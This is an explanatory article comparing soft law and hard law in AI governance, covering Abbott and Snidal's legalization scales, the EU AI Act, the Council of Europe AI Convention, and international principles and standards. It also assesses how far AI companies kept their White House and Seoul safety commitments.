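# Soft law and hard law in AI governance

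## What makes a rule soft or hard, and why choose soft law?

Soft law consists of rules that set expectations without fully binding anyone. Examples include a government's ethical guidelines for AI, an engineering society's technical standard, and a company's promise to test its models before releasing them. Hard law consists of statutes, regulations and treaties that are binding, specific about what they require, and enforced by a court or agency. The first rules for AI were soft law, and for years there were few others. Legislatures have since begun to write binding rules, most ambitiously in the European Union, and people who study AI governance disagree about how much of each AI needs.

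The terms "soft law" and "hard law" come from international law, where they have long been disputed. States have no government above them, so even a binding treaty may have nobody to enforce it, while a declaration with no legal force can change what states do. Some legal scholars reject the term "soft law" altogether. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reviews the objections of one of them, Jan Klabbers, who argues that a rule either binds or does not, and that soft instruments can become a smokescreen for officials who exercise power at citizens' expense.

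### Obligation, precision and delegation

In 2000, the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal offered a way to avoid this dispute by grading rules on three scales. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), which they wrote with three colleagues, defines the scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how exactly it specifies the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it.

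Abbott and Snidal define hard law as rules that score high on obligation, precision and delegation. They count a rule as precise even if courts or detailed regulations have to make it so later. An arrangement that is weaker on any of the three dimensions is soft law.

They write the grades as letters. A capital means a high level, a small letter a moderate one, and a dash a low one, though not necessarily zero, so {O,P,D} is the hardest law. For delegation, a council where member states meet and bargain gets a dash. A body that gathers information, monitors the members or gives non-binding rulings gets a small d, and one with real power to judge or administer gets a capital D.

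The scales move independently, and a high grade on one guarantees little about behaviour. In an example from *The Concept of Legalization*, drivers normally do 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles an hour less than usual. The vague rule slows them to 40, while a precise limit of 55 has no effect. Vagueness still tends to weaken a rule in practice, because people can read the rule in their own favour when no outside body can correct them.

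According to Shaffer and Pollack, whether it makes sense to grade rules from soft to hard depends on when you look at them. A judge interpreting a finished text must decide whether it is binding, but negotiators drafting one can make it more or less binding through exceptions, loose wording or the lack of a tribunal. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, prefer to separate hard from soft law by whether a rule is binding, and call Abbott and Snidal's approach a minority view. They define soft law as non-binding rules that either shape how people interpret binding ones or create expectations about future conduct, though they grant that no definition is objectively correct. Vague treaties, including one on AI, are hard law under their definition but soft law under Abbott and Snidal's.

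### What each kind costs and buys

Hard law makes a state's promises more credible to its partners, because breaking a binding promise risks legal sanctions and a worse reputation. If the state's parliament has also written the promise into domestic law, people in that country can use it against their own government. Hard law also reduces later bargaining. No agreement covers every situation, but a court or committee with authority over the text can settle new questions without renegotiation, as the World Trade Organization's committees and dispute panels do for trade. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect states to choose hard law where cooperation is worth a lot and cheating is both tempting and harmful.

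Because binding terms are difficult to escape, states fight over them fiercely and at length before agreeing. These contracting costs grow with the number of parties, the uncertainty of the facts and the difficulty of ratification at home. Binding rules also carry sovereignty costs, meaning the freedom a state gives up in matters it would rather decide alone. Softening a rule along any dimension can lower both. It lets parties who do not yet understand a problem act now and revise as they learn, and it lets parties who want different things agree to the same text. Some defenders of soft law add that states will promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. That is probably true, but states can also make bold promises because they do not expect to have to keep them.

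Guzman and Meyer give another reason to choose soft law, which they call loss avoidance. Sanctions between states mostly destroy value. When one state retaliates against another, both lose, and when a state damages its reputation, nobody gains. Harder law therefore deters some breaches but makes the remaining ones worse for everyone. In an invented example, a soft agreement has a 30% chance of breach, and the sanctions that follow a breach cause the parties a loss of 1. A hard version has a 20% chance of breach, with a loss of 5 from sanctions. If the breach itself does harm *h*, the expected loss is 0.3 × (*h* + 1) under the soft version and 0.2 × (*h* + 5) under the hard one. The hard version is better only when *h* is above 7, so the case for hard law grows stronger as the harm from a breach increases. The argument is much weaker within a single country, where a fine moves money from a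 company to the treasury and destroys little of it.

Most of this literature treats hard and soft law as alternatives or as complements, with soft rules preparing the ground for a treaty or filling in its details afterwards. Shaffer and Pollack add that they can also be antagonists, because states or companies that dislike an existing agreement may promote a new one to undermine it. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods, in which each side worked through the international bodies that suited it. In such disputes, delegates at a soft-law body begin to bargain as if they were writing a treaty, and the hard law becomes less predictable as rival norms accumulate. Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to complement each other where the powerful states agree, and to work against each other where those states disagree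 over who gains and have several forums to choose from. These are hypotheses illustrated by cases, so they are more useful as a warning than as a forecast.

Their article also cites the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means that behaviour matches the rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. Anyone judging AI pledges needs this distinction, because a company that promises to do what it already does complies perfectly even though the promise hasn't changed its behaviour.

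### Three AI instruments on the scales

The table below grades a set of company pledges, a treaty and a statute. The pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI developers made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The treaty is the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg that is separate from the European Union. The statute is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The grades apply Abbott and Snidal's theory, but Abbott and Snidal did not assign them. The theory's scales were meant for agreements among states, so they fit the company pledges a little less well.

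| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledges | Low: no legal penalty attaches to the pledge | Moderate: companies promise to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds, but choose the thresholds themselves | Low: no outside body rules on whether a company has kept its word | {–,p,–} |
| Framework Convention | High: a treaty that binds each party once it is in force | Low: parties must "adopt or maintain measures" toward broad goals | Moderate: a conference of the parties reviews how they carry it out | {O,–,d} |
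| AI Act | High: it binds companies directly | High: it sorts systems by risk and attaches duties, with technical standards to supply detail | High: regulators can fine and courts interpret | {O,P,D} |

Some of these grades are debatable. A strict grader would give the AI Act a small p until the standards are finished, and would give the Convention a dash for delegation because the states review one another. Either way, a voluntary pledge oddly scores higher on precision than a binding treaty.

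The Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, requires each party to adopt or maintain measures that keep AI activities consistent with human rights, protect democratic processes, respect human dignity and autonomy, secure "adequate" transparency and oversight, and ensure accountability for harm. These measures should vary with the severity and likelihood of the harm. Each state decides almost everything else. National security work is exempt as long as it respects international law, and the treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use.

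The Convention gives parties the most latitude over private companies. A party must apply the Convention to its public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it need only "address risks and impacts", and it declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union declared that it will apply the principles through the AI Act, so for companies selling there, a hard statute that already existed implements the soft treaty.

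The drafters chose this looseness on purpose. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2020 feasibility study in which the treaty's preparatory committee presented a "framework" convention as one option. The arguments for it were that detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The first two correspond to what Abbott and Snidal call uncertainty and sovereignty costs. Stoyanova finds that the negotiators lowered the level of protection over successive drafts, especially when they decided to regulate private actors only indirectly. She also argues that abstract duties need not be weak, because the treaty ties them to existing human rights law and courts can use its principles to develop that law. This is a plausible way for the treaty to harden over time, though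 it depends on judges using the principles for that purpose.

The follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, consists of the parties' official representatives and examines how far they are carrying out the treaty. It has nothing to examine yet because the Convention is not in force. According to the Council of Europe, the Convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council, have ratified it. As of December 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four had arrived on 5 December 2026,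 the treaty could not have entered into force before 1 April 2027. Until it does, the duty marked by the capital O in the table binds nobody. Signature alone creates at most an obligation not to undermine a treaty, and Guzman and Meyer note that lawyers dispute how far even that obligation goes.

### Persuasion with a penalty behind it

Abbott and Snidal explain how parties choose a rule, while Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* covers how a regulator should get companies to follow one. The book proposes a pyramid of responses. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade the company by explaining, advising and asking. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and at the peak it suspends or revokes the company's licence to operate. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator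 moves back down. Most dealings should stay at the base, where they are cheap for both sides.

The argument for starting with persuasion is that companies break rules for different reasons. Some want to comply but do not know how, and punishing them wastes goodwill. Others comply only when it serves their interests, and persuasion alone will not move them. A regulator usually cannot tell which kind it faces, so it tries persuasion first and chooses the next step based on the company's response. A self-interested company listens to advice when it believes that ignoring it will lead to a penalty. If the regulator's only sanction is closing the company down, it will rarely dare to use it, and the company knows that. The regulator therefore also needs intermediate penalties that are proportionate enough for it to actually impose.

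Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to who writes the rules. Under self-regulation, an industry or company writes and enforces its own rules. Under co-regulation, industry still writes or runs the detailed rules, but under a legal duty or a regulator's supervision. Ayres and Braithwaite favoured a version in which each company drafts rules to fit its own business, a regulator approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. This combines the company's knowledge of the technology with the state's power to penalise. A company's safety policy could have identical wording under self-regulation or co-regulation, but the consequences of ignoring it would differ.

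The pyramid depends on the regulator dealing with the same company repeatedly, being able to see what it does, and getting a second chance after a failure. Those conditions hold reasonably well for factory inspections. They are more doubtful for an AI developer whose internal testing outsiders cannot see, and they fail if the first serious breach causes a catastrophe.

### Marchant's case for soft law in AI

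Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has argued that AI must rely on soft law for now. His main reason is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than legislation can. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant (2019) adds that AI cuts across industries and agency jurisdictions, and that some of the worries it raises, from biased algorithms and lost jobs to the risks of a future superintelligence, fell under no agency's authority. Nobody could confidently predict the technology's direction, he also argues, and governments competing with one another were reluctant to slow it down. Waiting for a comprehensive statute would therefore mean having no rules in the meantime.

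Soft law fills the gap because almost anyone can make it and change it quickly. People can try several versions at once, see which works, and drop the rest. A voluntary code can deal with any concern its drafters think important, while an agency can act only within the powers a legislature has given it. Soft law can also bring companies and critics together on less hostile terms than rulemaking does. Because no national authority enacts it, it can apply across borders from the start.

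Marchant calls soft law a "second best" solution that is "often the only game in town, at least initially". He says that only the good companies comply, that the language is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, that some organisations use it to look as if they are dealing with a problem, and that it reassures the public less than government regulation does. He calls the lack of direct enforcement its Achilles' heel, and his remedy is indirect enforcement. An insurer can refuse cover to a company without a risk management programme, a funder can attach conditions to a grant, a business partner can demand certification, and a consumer protection agency can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

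Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez built a database of AI soft law. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they describe it as a scoping review, a broad search that maps what exists in a field. According to *Soft law 2.0*, the project's own account, they included programmes that fit the definition of soft law, dealt with the governance or management of AI, and had appeared by the end of 2019. They found 634 programmes. Only 20 dated from 2001 to 2014, and about 90% came from 2017 to 2019. More than half were recommendations or strategies, a quarter were statements of principle, 9% were standards, and less than 3% were certification or voluntary programmes.

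Governments wrote 36% of the soft law programmes, more than any other group, and alliances of government, business and non-profits wrote another 21%. In Europe governments wrote the most, while in the United States companies wrote about as many as the state did. Soft law in AI was therefore never simply industry regulating itself. Most programmes came from rich countries, and very few came from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. This weakens the claim that soft law reaches easily across borders, because a code that can formally apply anywhere may still reflect the concerns of a few countries.

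About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Even that figure overstates how enforceable they were, because the researchers counted internal measures such as staff training, a budget or a committee alongside verification by outsiders. It also doesn't show whether anyone carried the measures out. The data stop in 2019, before ChatGPT and the safety frameworks that the largest developers now publish, so the share may be different today.

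*Soft law 2.0* recommends building incentives into a programme from the start, and lists the wish to avoid stricter law as one of them. Video game publishers, for example, set up their rating system to avoid government regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid relies on the same motive: companies cooperate to avoid escalation to stricter measures. This is a problem for anyone who wants soft law to replace legislation permanently, because a legislature that credibly promised never to act would remove one of the main reasons to comply.

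Marchant restated his view in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), with examples from other fields. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards, which has given scientists a powerful incentive to comply. Fifteen years earlier, people insisted that only hard law would work for nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. He adds that soft rules can become hard without a vote, since courts may hold a company liable for ignoring principles its industry has accepted.

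The pacing argument has held up only in part. In 2019 Marchant thought it safe to say that no comprehensive regulation of AI would arrive for some time unless a disaster forced it, but the European Union adopted the AI Act five years later without one. Hard law also does not have to fix every detail in the statute, where the pacing problem is worst. Abbott and Snidal's definition covers laws that regulators make precise afterwards, and co-regulation does much the same with industry's help. Marchant's worry about motive has held up better. He wrote in 2021 that guidelines work when companies gain something by following them, such as products that work together or a better reputation. But AI also calls for guidelines that cost companies money, such as his example of a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people. Insurers and business partners will enforce a rule like that only if the manipulation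 harms their interests too.

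## What do the international principles and technical standards ask, and do they change behaviour?

Most AI soft law began as lists of ethical principles. Companies, ministries, universities, a federation of trade unions and at least one political party published such lists in the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of these documents and recorded which principles each one named. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. None of the eleven principles they identified appeared in all 84, and the least common, solidarity, appeared in six.

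Much of the overlap between the guidelines is in wording. Jobin and colleagues found that the organisations publishing them disagreed about what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. Under "transparency", some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted disclosure of a system's limitations or the money invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to propose audits, and companies tended to propose technical fixes. Some of the principles also conflict. Developers who want to remove bias from a model may need larger and more varied datasets, which can be hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. The guidelines left it unclear which principle should take priority.

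A later study, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023), more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries in five languages, and sorted their contents into 17 principles. About 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidelines, and only 2% contained practical tools for applying them. Even among government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. The study also repeats an example of the word "privacy" covering opposite policies. A 2018 Chinese white paper treated privacy as compatible with collecting data beyond what people had consented to, while an Indian strategy paper called for the population to learn enough about data collection to consent properly.

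Both samples lean heavily towards Europe and North America, as Marchant's database does. Counting documents also gives a company's web page the same weight as a text negotiated by dozens of governments. These studies are therefore good evidence of what organisations were willing to publish, but weak evidence of whether they would follow a principle that conflicted with their interests.

### The OECD Principles

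The first agreement on AI between governments was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Under its five principles, everyone who develops or uses AI should seek benefits for people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, keep systems secure and safe, and be accountable for how those systems work. It also has five recommendations for governments, such as funding research and preparing workers for change. According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first adherents were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries. The OECD now counts 47 adherents. In June 2019, the G20 endorsed principles drawn from the text, which brought in China and Russia,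 neither of them an OECD member.

All of this is very soft law. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment to make an effort, and its wording leaves plenty of discretion. For example, developers should explain the factors behind a decision "where feasible and useful", but nobody is responsible for deciding when that is.

The OECD has revised the text quickly, as Marchant would predict. In November 2023, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, it changed the definition of an AI system to make clear that generative models count. In May 2024 it made a broader revision, adding passages on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability. It also called for people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways, and for developers to manage risks together with their suppliers and users.

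Governments themselves do most of the monitoring. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee reports to its council on the Recommendation, and its 2024 report found that adherents were implementing it. The next report is due by 2029. The OECD (2026) has since launched an index that tracks each government's progress. The index may embarrass slow governments, but it scores countries, so it can't show whether developers behave differently.

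The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect on hard law than its principles have. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention use nearly the same words, and the OECD says that the United States and the United Nations use the definition too. A law's definition of AI determines which products it covers. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a law limited to systems that learn would miss software that follows fixed rules, and that only 55.5% of the documents they reviewed defined AI.

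### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 193 countries backed it and describes it as a consensus of all the world's recognised states. This slightly overstates the support, because the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

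UNESCO's Recommendation is much broader than the OECD's. Its eleven policy areas include gender, culture, the environment, health and education. It is also blunter in places, saying that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was among the countries that adopted it, which is hard to reconcile with its extensive use of AI surveillance.

UNESCO follows up more by helping countries than by inspecting them. In December 2022 it launched a readiness assessment, in which a government and outside experts examine the country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure and then publish recommendations. When Chile's report came out, UNESCO said it was working with more than fifty countries, but that count includes assessments at every stage, so not all of them had necessarily finished by then. India published its own in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release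 AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Countries can't fail the assessment, which is most useful to governments that want to regulate AI but lack the staff to work out how. Outside UNESCO, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rates national AI policies, and since 2022 its ratings have considered whether countries implement the Recommendation.

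The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and is about to leave again. It remains a full member until 31 December 2026, according to the State Department's July 2025 statement, reproduced in Eagle Forum's *No to UNESCO*. The department objected to "divisive social and cultural causes" and the admission of Palestine, which had little to do with AI. Leaving doesn't change American companies' legal duties, because the Recommendation never created any. But the country with most of the leading AI developers will no longer belong to the body that follows up on the Recommendation.

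### The Hiroshima Process

The OECD and UNESCO texts are aimed mainly at governments. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that meets with the European Union, produced two documents for the companies that build the most capable models. Both came from its Hiroshima Process, and people often confuse them.

The guiding principles are eleven short statements of what developers should do, such as look for risks before and after release, report what their systems can and cannot do, protect them against theft, and find ways to label AI-generated content. In December 2023 the G7 added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, and extended the set to everyone who works with AI. The code of conduct still applies only to developers of advanced systems. It follows the original eleven headings and adds detail. Under the heading on risk, for example, developers should combine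 internal tests with independent external ones and pay attention to risks from cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and models that help with biological or chemical weapons. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, the code is more precise than the principles but no more binding.

At first nobody collected evidence on whether companies followed the code. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and content labelling. Organisations take part voluntarily and answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its analysis of the first round, published in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies.

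Readers can use these reports to compare what companies claim, such as which ones describe outside testing and which describe only an internal committee. Specific claims also give regulators and journalists something to check. But the OECD does not audit the answers, and a report can't show that a test was good or that managers acted on the result. The reports also contain no information about developers who did not take part. They are poor evidence that the code changed anything, because many of the big developers ran safety tests before the questionnaire existed.

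### Two standards for managing risk

Principles leave companies to work out what to do in practice. Standards are supposed to help with that, but there are now a great many of them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related matters, and reports that companies are unsure which to follow. Two standards come up very often.

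The first is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is free and voluntary, and it divides AI risk management into four functions.

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, and write the policies they will work under.
- **Map:** work out where a system will be used, by whom, and who could be hurt.
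- **Measure:** test for the risks and track them over time.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and plan for failures.

A hospital applying NIST's guidance to software that decides which patients doctors see first would name a responsible manager, list the patients whom a mistake would harm, measure errors across different groups, and decide in advance when staff should overrule the software or switch it off. NIST doesn't set an acceptable error rate or inspect the hospital, which decides for itself how much risk to tolerate.

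Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like the older ISO standards for quality and information security. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign roles, assess risks and the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. The big difference from NIST's framework is that an organisation can be certified as meeting the standard. An independent auditor examines its records and interviews its staff, then usually returns every year until the certificate expires after three years. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

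To award a certificate, an auditor checks whether the company assessed a risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedure, but not whether any model is safe. A company that follows its procedure but assesses the risk badly can pass, so a certified developer could still release a dangerous model. Unlike the Hiroshima reports, certification involves an outsider who sees the records and can withdraw the certificate. Business customers can also demand certification in a contract, which is the kind of indirect enforcement Marchant hoped for. In Europe, though, the certificate does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the AI Act, which only harmonised standards can do.

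Who writes a standard also matters. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, report a general concern that civil society has little part in developing standards. Governments can also pressure the people who write them. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. A year earlier, the United States and the other OECD governments had added misinformation and environmental sustainability to the OECD text. Marchant praises how quickly soft law can be revised, but that speed also allows changes that defenders of soft law won't like.

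Some legislatures reward companies that follow these standards. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. If the state's attorney general sues, a company has a defence if it discovered the violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with NIST's companion guide for generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The standard remains voluntary in Texas, but a company that ignores it gives up a possible defence. This is consistent with Marchant's argument, although a company needs the defence only because a statute exists.

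### Are the principles ethics washing?

Ethics washing is the charge that companies or governments use ethical principles to look responsible and put off binding rules. Ben Wagner made this charge in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), arguing that organisations often turn to ethics because it looks easier than complying with regulation or human rights law. He also warned of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever principles suit it. The chapter proposes conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously, among them outside participation, independent oversight, open decision procedures and a clear account of how the commitment relates to existing law. Few of the documents in the mapping studies would do well against these conditions.

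Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) is in some ways more worrying, because its argument applies even if everyone is sincere. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics. But doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and a system that can take away their licences. AI developers have none of these to the same degree. They also owe duties to employers and shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* quotes Thilo Hagendorff's observation that AI ethics "lacks mechanisms to reinforce its own normative claims".

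Elettra Bietti argues in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that critics who dismiss all ethics as public relations treat moral reasoning as a mere instrument, just as the companies do. People still need that reasoning to judge whether a product or a law is good.

At least one experiment has directly tested whether a written code changes decisions. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios on matters such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. They showed some participants the code and told them to consider it, while a control group did not see it. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario,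 for students or professionals.

People sometimes read too much into this striking result. The decisions were hypothetical, the code covered computing in general, and 168 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Some of the professionals may have absorbed the code's values years before. The experiment also did not test a code backed by a manager, a training programme or a penalty. It is still good evidence that showing developers a document is not enough to change their decisions, which is most of what the critics need to show.

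Newer evidence from inside companies helps explain the result. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention when everyone else was trying to launch a product. Their goals were hard to express as the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. The study is qualitative, so it can't measure how common these problems are, but it suggests that a developer who knows and agrees with the principles may still lack the authority to act on them.

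### Drafts for later law

The best reply to the critics is that principles take effect slowly, by giving legislators words and ideas to use later. Wallach and colleagues note that states adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a non-binding text, and the United Nations turned much of it into two treaties in 1966. They would prefer a treaty on AI, but argue that governments should adopt soft rules first and build on them. In AI, the move from soft rules to law has sometimes been faster. The OECD definition was in the AI Act within a year of being revised, and the ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group preceded the Act. Golpayegani and colleagues describe the Act as a response to the limited practical effect of the non-binding texts.

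If the principles were meant to prevent regulation, they failed in Europe. It's harder to say they failed in the United States, where Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. The principles came before the EU's AI Act, but that doesn't prove they caused it, since its drafters would have needed a definition of AI even if the OECD hadn't written one.

Legislators also borrow some parts more fully than others. They could copy the definition almost word for word because governments had already argued over each phrase. But governments had agreed on little more than the words "fairness" and "transparency", so legislators had to decide for themselves what a company must disclose, to whom, and what happens if it refuses.

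## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

A promise to let outsiders test a model before its release is easier to check than a principle such as fairness. Since 2023 the leading AI developers have made several sets of such promises, usually at a government's request. They have kept many of those that required little of them. For others, there is no public evidence of whether they were kept. Several developers have since rewritten the most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

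### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company promised to:

- test its models for dangerous abilities, using both its own staff and outsiders (a practice called red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
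- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties;
- develop ways, such as watermarks, for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what its models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
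- develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any released at the time, so a company that never built one had promised very little. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

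*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the White House text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and anything published after 31 December 2024.

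The average score was 53.3%, though the paper's abstract gives 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%.

The companies scored worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The average for bounties and other outside reporting was 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. The highest average was 92.2%, for watermarking and related tools, but companies that made no audio or image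 models got those points automatically. The eight that did make them still averaged 83.9%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. Elsewhere, the scoring was generous. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

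The study can't show that the pledges changed anything, because it has no comparison group of companies that made no pledge. Its search also covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before the first signatures. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 44.6%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, this is what Raustiala calls compliance without effectiveness. The study does establish that, more than a year after most of these companies made promises to the White House, outsiders could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after any such pledge, listing what they did for each part.

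### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more precise. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, under which each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If the company could not keep a model below the thresholds, it would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it. The signatories noted that their approaches might evolve and promised to explain any changes publicly.

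Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed just before the February 2025 deadline, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tracked which companies published safety policies. The table shows its findings as of December 2025, from *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
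| A different kind of document (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had listed the same 12 companies in March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline. The list doesn't show exactly which of them met the deadline, but xAI clearly missed it, since it had only a draft in March and finished its framework later. None of the other eight companies published a framework during the rest of the year. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

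The companies had promised more than to publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories that February and found that ten had failed to fulfil every component in public. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. It also judged all the risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

METR compared the contents of the 12 frameworks. Nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight had conditions for halting deployment, and seven had conditions for halting development. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks and xAI's draft had neither halting condition. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. So about a month after the deadline, six of the 20 signatories had written down when they would stop developing a model and when they would stop deploying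 one, the most important commitment in the Seoul text.

### Do companies follow their own frameworks?

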